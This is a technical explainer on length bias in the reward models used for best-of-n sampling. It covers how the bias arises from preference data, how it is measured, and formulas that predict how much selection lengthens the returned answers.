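# Length bias in best-of-n sampling and reward-model reranking

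## How best-of-n sampling works and where length enters

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without further training. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model trained on human or AI preferences gives each one a numerical score, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. If the score rises with length for reasons unrelated to quality, this method tends to select long answers, and more so as n grows. Researchers call this fault in the score "length bias". Its strength varies a good deal between reward models, and several recent ones favour shorter answers in some settings.

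### One prompt, four answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt gives a different answer on almost every run. Suppose the prompt is "Why do leaves turn red in autumn?" and n is 4. The answers, lengths and scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Content | Length in words | Score |
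|---|---|---|---|
| A | Names the red pigment | 50 | 0.7 |
| B | Names the pigment and explains why it appears | 100 | 1.8 |
| C | Same facts as A, after a long preamble | 200 | 1.4 |
| D | Same explanation as B, less clear, with a closing summary | 250 | 2.0 |

Best-of-4 returns D and discards the rest. The size of the lead makes no difference, so D would also have won with a score of 1.81. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes the procedure the same way, as n independent draws followed by a maximum. Reranking strictly means ordering a fixed set of candidates by a score, and best-of-n keeps only the first. But usage is loose, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "reranking" and "rejection sampling" as other names for best-of-n.

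An early use of the method with a reward model was in summarisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, mainly used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model until its summaries earn higher rewards. As a simpler alternative, they drew N summaries from an unadjusted model and kept the one with the highest reward, with N as high as 2,048 in one experiment. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, applied best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 to a version of GPT-3 that looked things up on the web before answering. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Best-of-64 required extra computing time because the model had to write 64 answers for every one it delivered.

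Jacobson and colleagues describe best-of-n as a widely used form of test-time compute. The score can measure preferences or, for mathematics and code, correctness. Researchers also use best-of-n to test reward models. In *BiasReducer* (2026), for instance, several versions of one reward model scored the same pools of 16, 64 and 256 candidates, so any difference between the chosen answers came from the scoring alone.

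### How a reward model gets its scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on comparisons in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which the prompt asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date and also many times longer. The label doesn't show which difference mattered, so the reward model has to learn from thousands of such pairs which properties preferred answers tend to have.

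The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Then

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In words, the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on how much higher its score is than the other's. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the comparisons, which pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's.

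In the invented example, D leads B by 0.2 points, so the reward model predicts that people would choose D over B only about 55 times in 100. Best-of-4 still returns D, because it selects the highest score no matter how small the lead is.

The formula also determines scores only relative to one another, since adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference. Scores are therefore comparable only among answers to the same prompt, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, and a 2.0 on one prompt may mean something different from a 2.0 on another.

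A trained reward model only approximates true quality, so the score used to select answers is called the proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues attributed their model's limits to its small capacity and to its training data, a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. The gold reward is whatever stands for true quality in an experiment. Ideally it would be human judgement, but that is expensive at the scale these experiments need, so Gao and colleagues simulated it. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxies on those labels, selected answers with a proxy, and measured the result with the large model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) follows the same plan with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion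 parameters.

A gold reward model is also trained on preferences, so it may have a length bias of its own. If it does, the experiment will count longer answers as better.

### Length bias and the justified preference for a fuller answer

Length bias means that the score depends on an answer's length in a way that its quality does not justify. Usually, long responses get high scores "regardless of the actual helpfulness", as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes. The score can also favour short answers without reason, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs of this overcorrection in reward models trained to avoid length bias.

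Stiennon and colleagues tested for the usual form of length bias, a preference for longer text. They asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, and checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their larger reward model favoured the improved version 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for a separate group of human judges. (An appendix to the same paper gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the appendix shows no such gap, with 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for the humans.

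Longer answers are sometimes better, however, and in those cases it is correct to score them higher. In the same paper, annotators compared the standard reference summaries for a set of news articles with the first three sentences of each article. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and they averaged 6.23 on a seven-point scale, against 5.54 for the reference summaries. The researchers suspected an error and looked at 20 cases in which the annotators had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of them, the reference summary had left out one of the article's key points. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise notes a class of length-sensitive prompts on which annotators favour the longer response. Whether a longer answer is better depends on whether the extra words add something the reader needs, which cannot be determined from a word count.

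If each score in the example of the four answers about leaves is the sum of a quality part and a bonus of 0.4 points per 100 words, the quality parts are 0.5 for A, 1.4 for B, 0.6 for C and 1.0 for D. B is the best answer by 0.4 points, but D is selected because it is 150 words longer and gets 0.6 more in bonus. The bonus is modest. When two equally good answers differ by 100 words, it raises the predicted preference for the longer one from 50% to 60%. A real reward model outputs a single number, so this breakdown isn't visible.

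Selection lengthens answers in this way only if the candidates differ in length and the score depends on length among those candidates. If all four answers had been 100 words long, each would have received the same bonus and B would have won. When a prompt calls for a one-word reply, the candidates barely differ in length, so a biased score has almost no effect on the length of the selected answer.

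Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation that matters is the one between reward and length within a prompt. In the example this is 0.70, although the correlation of length with the quality part is only 0.09. The pooled correlation, which mixes answers to many prompts, can be very different. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to all answers about recipes, which are long, and low scores to all answers to yes-or-no questions, which are short. The pooled correlation would be strong even if length made no difference to the reward within any prompt.

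### Measuring how far selection goes and whether it helps

Experiments usually measure how strongly they select by KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from the model's own distribution. The number of samples, n, is an awkward scale because going from 1 to 10 changes far more than going from 1,001 to 1,010. KL divergence is the average, over returned answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under best-of-n than in a single draw. At n = 1 the two distributions are the same, so the divergence is zero. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Stiennon and colleagues list 1.2 for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. At n = 64, selection has made the returned answers about 24 times likelier, taking a geometric average.

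The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is calculated from n alone, so a reward model that only counted words would produce the same divergence as a perfect judge of quality, ties aside. The divergence measures the amount of selection but not what the selection favoured. Gao and colleagues add that it is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward.

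Researchers often test whether the returned answers are better by having a judge, frequently another language model, compare them with answers from a fixed baseline. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the returned answers win. AlpacaEval, a common test of this kind, has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo for both the baseline answers and the judgements, and a win rate of 50% means parity with the baseline. Such judges also have a length bias. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%. Researchers who rely on raw win rates can therefore mistake longer answers for better ones, which is the error that a study of length bias is meant to detect.

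Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's past decisions, with three terms:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ beats baseline } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The model term measures the model's overall strength relative to the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly the judge responds to length for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer 2,000 words longer gains little over one 1,000 words longer. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities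 over all instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would be if both sides wrote answers of equal length. Stiennon and colleagues used a similar method with fewer terms in 2020, and found that about 5 percentage points of their model's advantage over the reference summaries was associated with length.

With the adjustment, the win rates of the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model moved closer together, to 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The leaderboard also lists one system, Samba-CoE-v0.2, both with and without best-of-16. Selection raised its raw win rate by 5.2 points, from 21.8% to 27.0%, and made its average answer about 7% longer. Its length-controlled win rate rose by only 3.9 points, though this is a single pair of entries.

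A developer can exploit the adjustment by cutting every weak answer to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the controlled one was 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%. They also acknowledge that the method assumes one wants to compare answers as if they had the same length, which is not always the case. When Stiennon and colleagues applied a similar correction to the news summaries, the rating of the three opening sentences fell from 6.23 to 5.68, close to the 5.54 of the references, even though the annotators had often had good reason to prefer the longer text. A gain that disappears under length control may have come from padding or from useful content that took more words.

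## Why reward models score longer answers higher, and when they do not

Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, and in several common data sets the longer answer wins more often. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in the WebGPT comparisons, which Nakano and colleagues had collected from human judges. The figure was 59.6% in Stack, a set of technical questions from the StackExchange websites, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of machine-written conversations. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), report 58% for a test set drawn from Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

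The imbalance probably has different causes in different datasets. WebGPT annotators chose between two answers, so a longer answer could win because it covered more or because the annotator took its length as a sign of effort. Stack takes its labels from upvotes, which readers give for many reasons. RLCD labeled answers by the prompts that produced them, without comparing the answers. The prompt for the "worse" answer included an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the model presumably wrote less when told to be unhelpful.

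*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer than the rejected ones, but were often no better on the criteria that matter for patients' safety.

### How a small imbalance becomes a shortcut

Suppose a reward model could detect only which of two answers was longer. If the longer answer wins 58% of the training comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when that answer scores $\ln(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.32$ points more. The example about leaves used a similar invented bonus of 0.4 points per 100 words. A real reward model also processes the text, but length is much easier to detect than accuracy or clarity, and using it lowers the loss.

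Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe length as a confounder in *Loose lips sink ships*. Length correlates with the features that people care about, so a reward model can predict many of the labels from length without learning those features. The shortcut also works on held-out comparisons from the same source, because they have the same correlation, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal it.

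Favoring longer answers accounts for a good part of some reward models' accuracy above chance. The model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT agreed with the human choice in 61.5% of test comparisons. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the human choice about 55.7% of the time, achieving about half of the model's improvement over random guessing. The proportion is similar for their other two data sets.

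They then calculated the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to each prompt, and averaged it over prompts. The average was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Correlation within a prompt is the kind that affects best-of-n.

An imbalance as small as 55.7% to 44.3% can lead to a correlation as high as 0.72 because a correlation measures how closely the score tracks length, not how many points extra length adds. If a reward model has learned little apart from a small length bonus, that bonus explains most of the differences between its scores, and the correlation is high. WebGPT fits this account, since it had the lowest accuracy of the three and the highest correlation.

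Singhal and colleagues found similar evidence during training, when they tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in each comparison. Most gaps stayed near zero, meaning that the model learned little from most of the data. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, whether or not annotators had preferred it. The researchers suspect that a small number of "easy" comparisons, in which the longer answer is preferred, disproportionately influence what the model learns.

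Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in more recent models. Their uncorrected reward model based on Gemma2-9B identified the preferred answer 80.9% of the time when that answer was the longer of the two, but only 47.6% of the time when it was the shorter, slightly worse than chance. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 80.7% and 56.9%.

The strength of the bias depends on the model as well as the data. On one set of conversations, Shen and colleagues found that the correlation between reward and length ranged from 0.18 to 0.39 across three language models. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) report that some combinations of model and data set in their preliminary experiments led to no length exploitation.

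### Balancing the data by length

If the imbalance causes the bias, removing it should reduce the bias. Singhal and colleagues grouped comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers, in 10-token steps. They discarded comparisons until the preferred answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount, and trained new reward models on the rest.

| Data set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
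|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing eliminated the positive correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points. The WebGPT reward model was then barely better than chance. The Stack model still chose correctly 61.9% of the time with almost no dependence on length, so reward models can learn something other than length from that data.

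The lost accuracy is hard to interpret. Length may have carried real information about quality. But if the test comparisons favour longer answers, as the training data did, a model that ignores length will also lose the points it used to gain by favouring them. Balancing also leaves less data to train on. Bu and colleagues repeated the experiment on WebGPT with a different base model, Vicuna-7B. Accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 59.1%, while the correlation fell from 0.51 to −0.11.

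On RLCD, however, balancing hardly changed the correlation between length and score. One possible explanation is that balancing stops length from predicting the label, but other properties, such as the amount of detail, can still predict it. If more detailed answers are also longer, their scores will rise with length even though the model has learned nothing about length itself.

Singhal and colleagues had more success with a different change to the training data. They kept the original comparisons and added new ones, in which a rejected answer to the right prompt beats a preferred answer to some other prompt. To rank these pairs correctly, a reward model has to score answers on whether they fit the prompt. The winning answer in the added pairs is probably the shorter one more often than not, so the pairs also offset some of the length imbalance in the original data. The correlation between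 length and reward fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Between a third and a half of the original correlation was therefore unnecessary for predicting preferences, which is good evidence that much of it came from using length as a shortcut.

### The reward rises fastest among short answers

A single correlation measures only the linear relation between length and reward. Zhao and colleagues wanted to find the actual shape of the relation and remove it from the score. They trained a small neural network, given only the length of an answer, to produce an output that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. The best possible output follows the average reward at each length.

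Zhao and colleagues found that the reward rose almost in proportion to length for answers shorter than 100 tokens. Beyond 100 tokens, it levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. Lengthening an answer from 40 to 90 tokens would therefore raise its score noticeably, but going from 300 to 350 would make little difference. The same reward model could have a strong length bias on prompts with brief answers and almost none on prompts that call for an essay.

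However, the curve isn't a pure measure of bias. The small network's only input was an answer's length, so it could not separate an unjustified bonus from real quality that tends to come with length. Very short answers are often incomplete, so part of the steep initial rise may be deserved. The researchers also fitted the curve to answers from many prompts together, so the curve includes differences between prompts that have no effect on best-of-n.

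### Newer reward models and padded answers

An experimenter can separate length from quality by changing the number of words in an answer while keeping its content fixed. *One Bias After Another* describes such a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at two to three times the length, keeping the final answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

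Each reward model scored all three solutions. The researchers counted how often the concise correct solution beat the incorrect one, and how often the verbose correct solution did. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often in both comparisons. It can give the concise and verbose versions different scores, as long as extra words don't cause an incorrect solution to win.

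| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats incorrect | Verbose correct solution beats incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, favors longer answers. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was much longer, which is still less often than a program that always picked the solution with more words.

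The four newer models were biased against verbose answers instead. All of them distinguished correct from incorrect solutions fairly well when the lengths were similar, but did worse when the correct one was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B's score fell 25 points, to near chance. The four models' developers had used curated training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias.

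Some of the drop could be justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model that rewrites a solution at nearly three times its length may introduce mistakes or make the reasoning harder to follow. But many of the rewrites would have to be bad to explain a loss of 25 points, and the five reward models responded to the same texts in opposite directions.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The verbosity test uses deliberately padded text, whereas best-of-n chooses among the model's own answers to a single prompt. What matters for best-of-n is therefore the correlation between length and reward within each prompt, which can have the opposite sign from the correlation pooled across prompts.

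To see why, write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = a_x + d(x,y),$$

where $a_x$ is the average score of all the answers to prompt $x$, and $d(x,y)$ is how far answer $y$ lies above or below that average. Every candidate for the same prompt shares the same $a_x$, so only $d$ affects which one wins. A pooled correlation also includes the differences in $a_x$ between prompts.

These invented scores for three answers to each of two prompts show how misleading that can be.

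| Prompt | Lengths in words | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tomato a fruit? | 20, 40, 60 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 |
| How do I make tomato soup? | 220, 240, 260 | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 |

Over all six answers, the correlation between length and score is 0.97. Within each prompt it is −1, and best-of-3 returns the shortest answer for both prompts. A developer who calculated only the pooled correlation would try to correct a bias towards long answers, and would worsen the existing bias towards short ones.

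Real reward models show a milder version of the same discrepancy. *One Bias After Another* scored 64 candidates for each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts with the same five reward models. The pooled correlation between length and reward averaged 0.316 in absolute value, but the within-prompt correlation averaged about 0.10. Squaring these figures shows that a linear fit on length could account for roughly 10% of the variation in reward in the pooled data and 1% among the candidates for a single prompt.

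Results differ greatly between models and between tasks, which the averages do not show. The first column of figures in this table gives pooled rank correlations from RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. The other two columns give within-prompt correlations.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompt | GSM8K, within prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
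| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest example. Among candidates for the same AlpacaEval prompt, it slightly favoured shorter answers, although its pooled correlation of 0.369 suggests a preference for longer ones. It also penalised padding more than any other model in the verbosity test. The three newer Skywork models penalised padded mathematics answers too, but mildly favoured longer answers on AlpacaEval, so a reward model can be biased towards length on one kind of prompt and against it on another.

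On GSM8K, the newer reward models' scores have almost no within-prompt correlation with length, although the same models lost 8 to 25 points when the correct solution was verbose. This is probably because a model's ordinary attempts at a problem rarely differ in length as much as a normal solution and a padded one. If so, the penalty for padding would have little effect on best-of-n unless the model generating the candidates sometimes pads its answers heavily.

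The within-prompt figures for these five models are all well below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023. The difference is not clear evidence of progress, because the two studies used different prompts, different models to write the answers and different numbers of candidates. On AlpacaEval, the figure for the 2023 DeBERTa model (0.168) is also not far from that for Skywork-Llama-8B (0.134), which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time of the study. A mean near zero doesn't guarantee that length is irrelevant, either. If the score rose with length on half the prompts and fell with it on the other half, the mean would be zero even though length affected nearly every choice.

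### A shortcut, or a sign of useful content

Researchers disagree about how much of the dependence on length is a fault. Shen and colleagues treat it as one because length alone should not determine whether an answer is helpful and harmless. Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the question. In their view, someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" usually wants a full one, whereas someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct reply. Removing the influence of length for both questions would make the reward model worse at judging answers to the first. Zhao and colleagues, who built a method for removing length bias, concede that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them explicitly, so the ideal correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

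Bu and colleagues support their argument with error rates on two groups of WebGPT comparisons. An ordinary reward model was wrong on 19% of the comparisons they call length-sensitive and 64% of those they call length-neutral. After balancing, the rates were 44% and 37%. They call this overcorrection because errors on length-sensitive comparisons more than doubled. But they grouped the comparisons by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. A reward model that only stopped using length as a shortcut would also do worse where the longer answer had won and better where it had lost. The figures fit their view but can't establish that length was a legitimate reason for the preferences.

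Singhal and colleagues tested more directly whether longer answers are better. They drew eight answers to each prompt, kept the longest without using a reward model, and had a panel of language-model judges compare it with an ordinary answer. If longer answers were generally better, the longest of eight should have won clearly. It won 48% of the time on WebGPT, 52% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, and only the Stack result differed significantly from 50%. Because such judges often favour longer text, the lack of a clear gain on WebGPT and RLCD is stronger evidence against a benefit from length. Yet on those two sets, the within-prompt correlations between length and the standard reward models' scores were 0.72 and 0.67, far stronger than any benefit the judges detected would justify.

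Longer answers can even be worse on average. In the GSM8K data, the incorrect solutions were on average 13 words longer than the correct ones before any rewriting, so a perfect judge of mathematics might score longer solutions slightly lower. A within-prompt correlation between length and score is evidence of length bias only if it differs from the correlation between length and quality for that kind of prompt, which few studies measure.

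## How taking the maximum turns a weak correlation into longer answers

A reward model can lengthen the answers that best-of-n returns even if length explains only a few per cent of the variation in its scores. If higher-scoring answers are slightly longer on average, the highest-scoring of 64 answers will tend to be noticeably longer than average, because its score is far above average. A short formula gives the size of the effect under two simplifying assumptions.

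### From a correlation to an expected length

The lengths of the answers that a language model might write to one prompt have mean $\mu_L$ and standard deviation $\sigma_L$. Let $\rho$ be the within-prompt correlation between reward and length. The derivation assumes that the rewards are normally distributed and that the average length of answers with a given reward is a linear function of that reward.

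Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's reward exceeds the mean reward. The straight line is then

$$E[L \mid z] = \mu_L + \rho\,\sigma_L\, z.$$

With a correlation of 0.17 between score and length, answers that score one standard deviation above the mean are, on average, 0.17 standard deviations longer than the mean length. Individual answers vary widely around that average.

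Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest $z$. It looks only at the reward, so it doesn't favour answers that are unusually long or short for their reward. Replacing $z$ with the average value of the highest $z$ among n answers therefore gives the expected length of the returned answer. That average is the expected maximum, $m_n$:

$$E[L_{\text{returned}}] = \mu_L + \rho\,\sigma_L\, m_n.$$

This is a standard result in order statistics, the study of ranked samples. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, credits it to David and Galambos and states it for two jointly normal variables. The formula for the mean needs only the two assumptions above, so the lengths don't have to be normal.

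The expected maximum depends only on n. A draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)$, so all n draws fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging over it gives

$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version for any rank. The integral has no simple closed form, but computers evaluate it easily, and Chen and Tyler (1999) found a good approximation, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/n})$. According to the comparison of methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, it is typically about 0.02 too low for n up to 1,000.

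### An example with 200-word answers

Suppose a model's answers to some prompt average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 60. The example is hypothetical, but the two correlations are realistic. DeBERTa's correlation on AlpacaEval was about 0.17, and 0.6 is within the range that Singhal and colleagues measured. The last column shows what would happen if the reward were the number of words and the lengths were normally distributed.

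| n | $m_n$ | Words returned, correlation 0.17 | Words returned, correlation 0.6 | Words in the longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 210 | 237 | 262 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 218 | 264 | 306 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 224 | 284 | 341 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 229 | 302 | 370 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 233 | 317 | 394 |

At n = 64, selecting by reward adds 24 words (12%) with the weaker correlation and 84 words (42%) with the stronger one. Choosing the longest answer would add 141 words. The correlation between reward and length is the fraction of that increase that selecting by reward produces.

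A negative correlation shortens the answers by the same rule. With AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation of −0.061 on AlpacaEval, best-of-64 would return answers of about 191 words in this example.

These are averages over many repetitions, and a single returned answer can be much longer or shorter. For jointly normal variables, Pham gives the variance of the returned length as $\sigma_L^2(1-\rho^2+\rho^2 v_n)$, where $v_n$ is the variance of the largest of n standard normal draws, about 0.2 for n = 64. At a correlation of 0.17, the returned lengths have a standard deviation of 59 words, almost the same as before selection. About a third of them are still shorter than 200 words, compared with only about one in 20 at a correlation of 0.6. A developer who read a few dozen returned answers could easily miss the effect at 0.17.

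When reward correlates only weakly with length, the returned answer usually isn't the longest one. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports simulations in which two normal variables must have a correlation of about 0.83 for the same item out of 16 to rank first on both half the time, and about 0.90 for 64 items. Finding that best-of-n rarely picks the longest candidate is therefore no evidence that the reward model is free of length bias.

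Jacobson and colleagues point out that a batch of answers written in parallel is finished only when its longest answer is, so the longest candidate does affect how long the user waits. In the example, a user of best-of-64 waits for an answer of about 341 words to finish, whichever answer the reward model selects.

### How much of the reward gain goes to length

Adding 12% to the length doesn't mean that 12% of the selection went to length. To calculate that share, split the reward into a part that depends on length and a part that doesn't:

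$$r = \mu_r + b\,(L-\mu_L) + q.$$

Here $b$ is the increase in reward per extra word, and $q$ is everything else that affects the reward. We assume that $L$ and $q$ are independent and normal, so the variance of the reward is $\sigma_r^2 = b^2\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_q^2$, and the correlation between reward and length is $\rho = b\,\sigma_L/\sigma_r$.

Best-of-n raises the reward by $\sigma_r m_n$ on average. It also makes the answer $\rho\,\sigma_L m_n$ words longer, and each of those words is worth $b$ points, so the length part of the reward rises by

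$$b\,\rho\,\sigma_L m_n = \rho^2\,\sigma_r m_n.$$

For every n, length accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the total reward gain, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and reward. This share is 3% at a correlation of 0.17 and 36% at 0.6. A weak correlation can therefore make answers noticeably longer even though almost all of the reward gain comes from their other properties.

Gao and colleagues derive the same split for a proxy reward that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Their noise corresponds to length in the split above. Selection raises the two parts in proportion to their variances, so the gold reward rises by less than the proxy reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) applies this model to best-of-n and treats the gold reward as a constant fraction of the proxy reward.

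The same split gives the quality lost to the bias. Suppose $q$ is true quality. Selecting by the biased score raises $q$ by $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_r m_n$, while selecting by $q$ alone would raise it by $\sigma_q m_n$, which equals $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sigma_r m_n$. The biased score therefore achieves a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the possible improvement, or 98.5% at a correlation of 0.17 and 80% at 0.6. At 0.6, best-of-64 with the biased score improves quality about as much as best-of-20 would without the bias. In this model, the weak bias loses very little of the possible improvement and mainly makes the selected answers longer.

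In a real reward model, however, $q$ includes random errors and biases towards other things, such as a confident tone, as well as quality. The length part also reflects some real quality, because fuller answers are sometimes better. Gao and colleagues describe a less favourable case, in which length and quality are correlated only because both increase with informativeness, and selecting for length gives longer answers that are no better. This is less of a danger for best-of-n if longer candidates for the same prompt also tend to be more informative.

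### Why the growth slows

In the example with a correlation of 0.6, going from 1 sample to 4 adds 37 words to the average answer. Going from 4 to 16 adds another 27, from 16 to 64 adds 21, and from 64 to 256 adds 17, although each step quadruples the number of samples. Best-of-8 lengthens the average answer by half as much as best-of-256.

An additional answer changes the result only if it beats all the earlier ones. The 5th answer has a 1 in 5 chance of doing so, and the 65th has a 1 in 65 chance. When a late answer wins, it usually wins by a small margin, because high scores in a normal distribution quickly become rarer as they increase.

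A simple upper bound on $m_n$ is $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which grows very slowly but is too high for practical values of n. It gives 2.88 for n = 64 and 3.72 for n = 1,000, while the true values are 2.34 and 3.24. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) subtracts a standard correction, $(\ln\ln n+\ln 4\pi)/(2\sqrt{2\ln n})$. This gives 3.12 for n = 1,000, roughly the most likely value of the maximum. The average is a little higher because the maximum is occasionally very large.

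The same slow growth means that large gains require very many samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) considers a reward that averages separate contributions from each of the $m$ symbols in a sequence. The number of samples needed to raise that average by $\epsilon$ grows exponentially with $m\epsilon^2$, because good and bad symbols tend to cancel out in a long sequence, so most sequences score close to the mean.

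### Where the formula breaks down

Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a low temperature the candidates resemble one another, so their lengths vary less. If the standard deviation in the example fell from 60 to 30 words and the correlation stayed at 0.17, best-of-64 would add 12 words instead of 24. At temperature zero the candidates are identical and selection has no effect. A high temperature makes the lengths vary more, but it can also produce long, rambling answers that score badly, which would lower the correlation or make it negative. A developer who changes the temperature therefore has to measure $\mu_L$, $\sigma_L$ and $\rho$ again.

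A token limit cuts off the longest answers. If the limit were equivalent to 300 words, about 5% of the answers in the example would reach it, and the longest of 64 would nearly always have 300 words instead of the 341 in the table. An answer cut off mid-sentence may also get a low score, so the average reward could rise with length up to the limit and drop sharply there.

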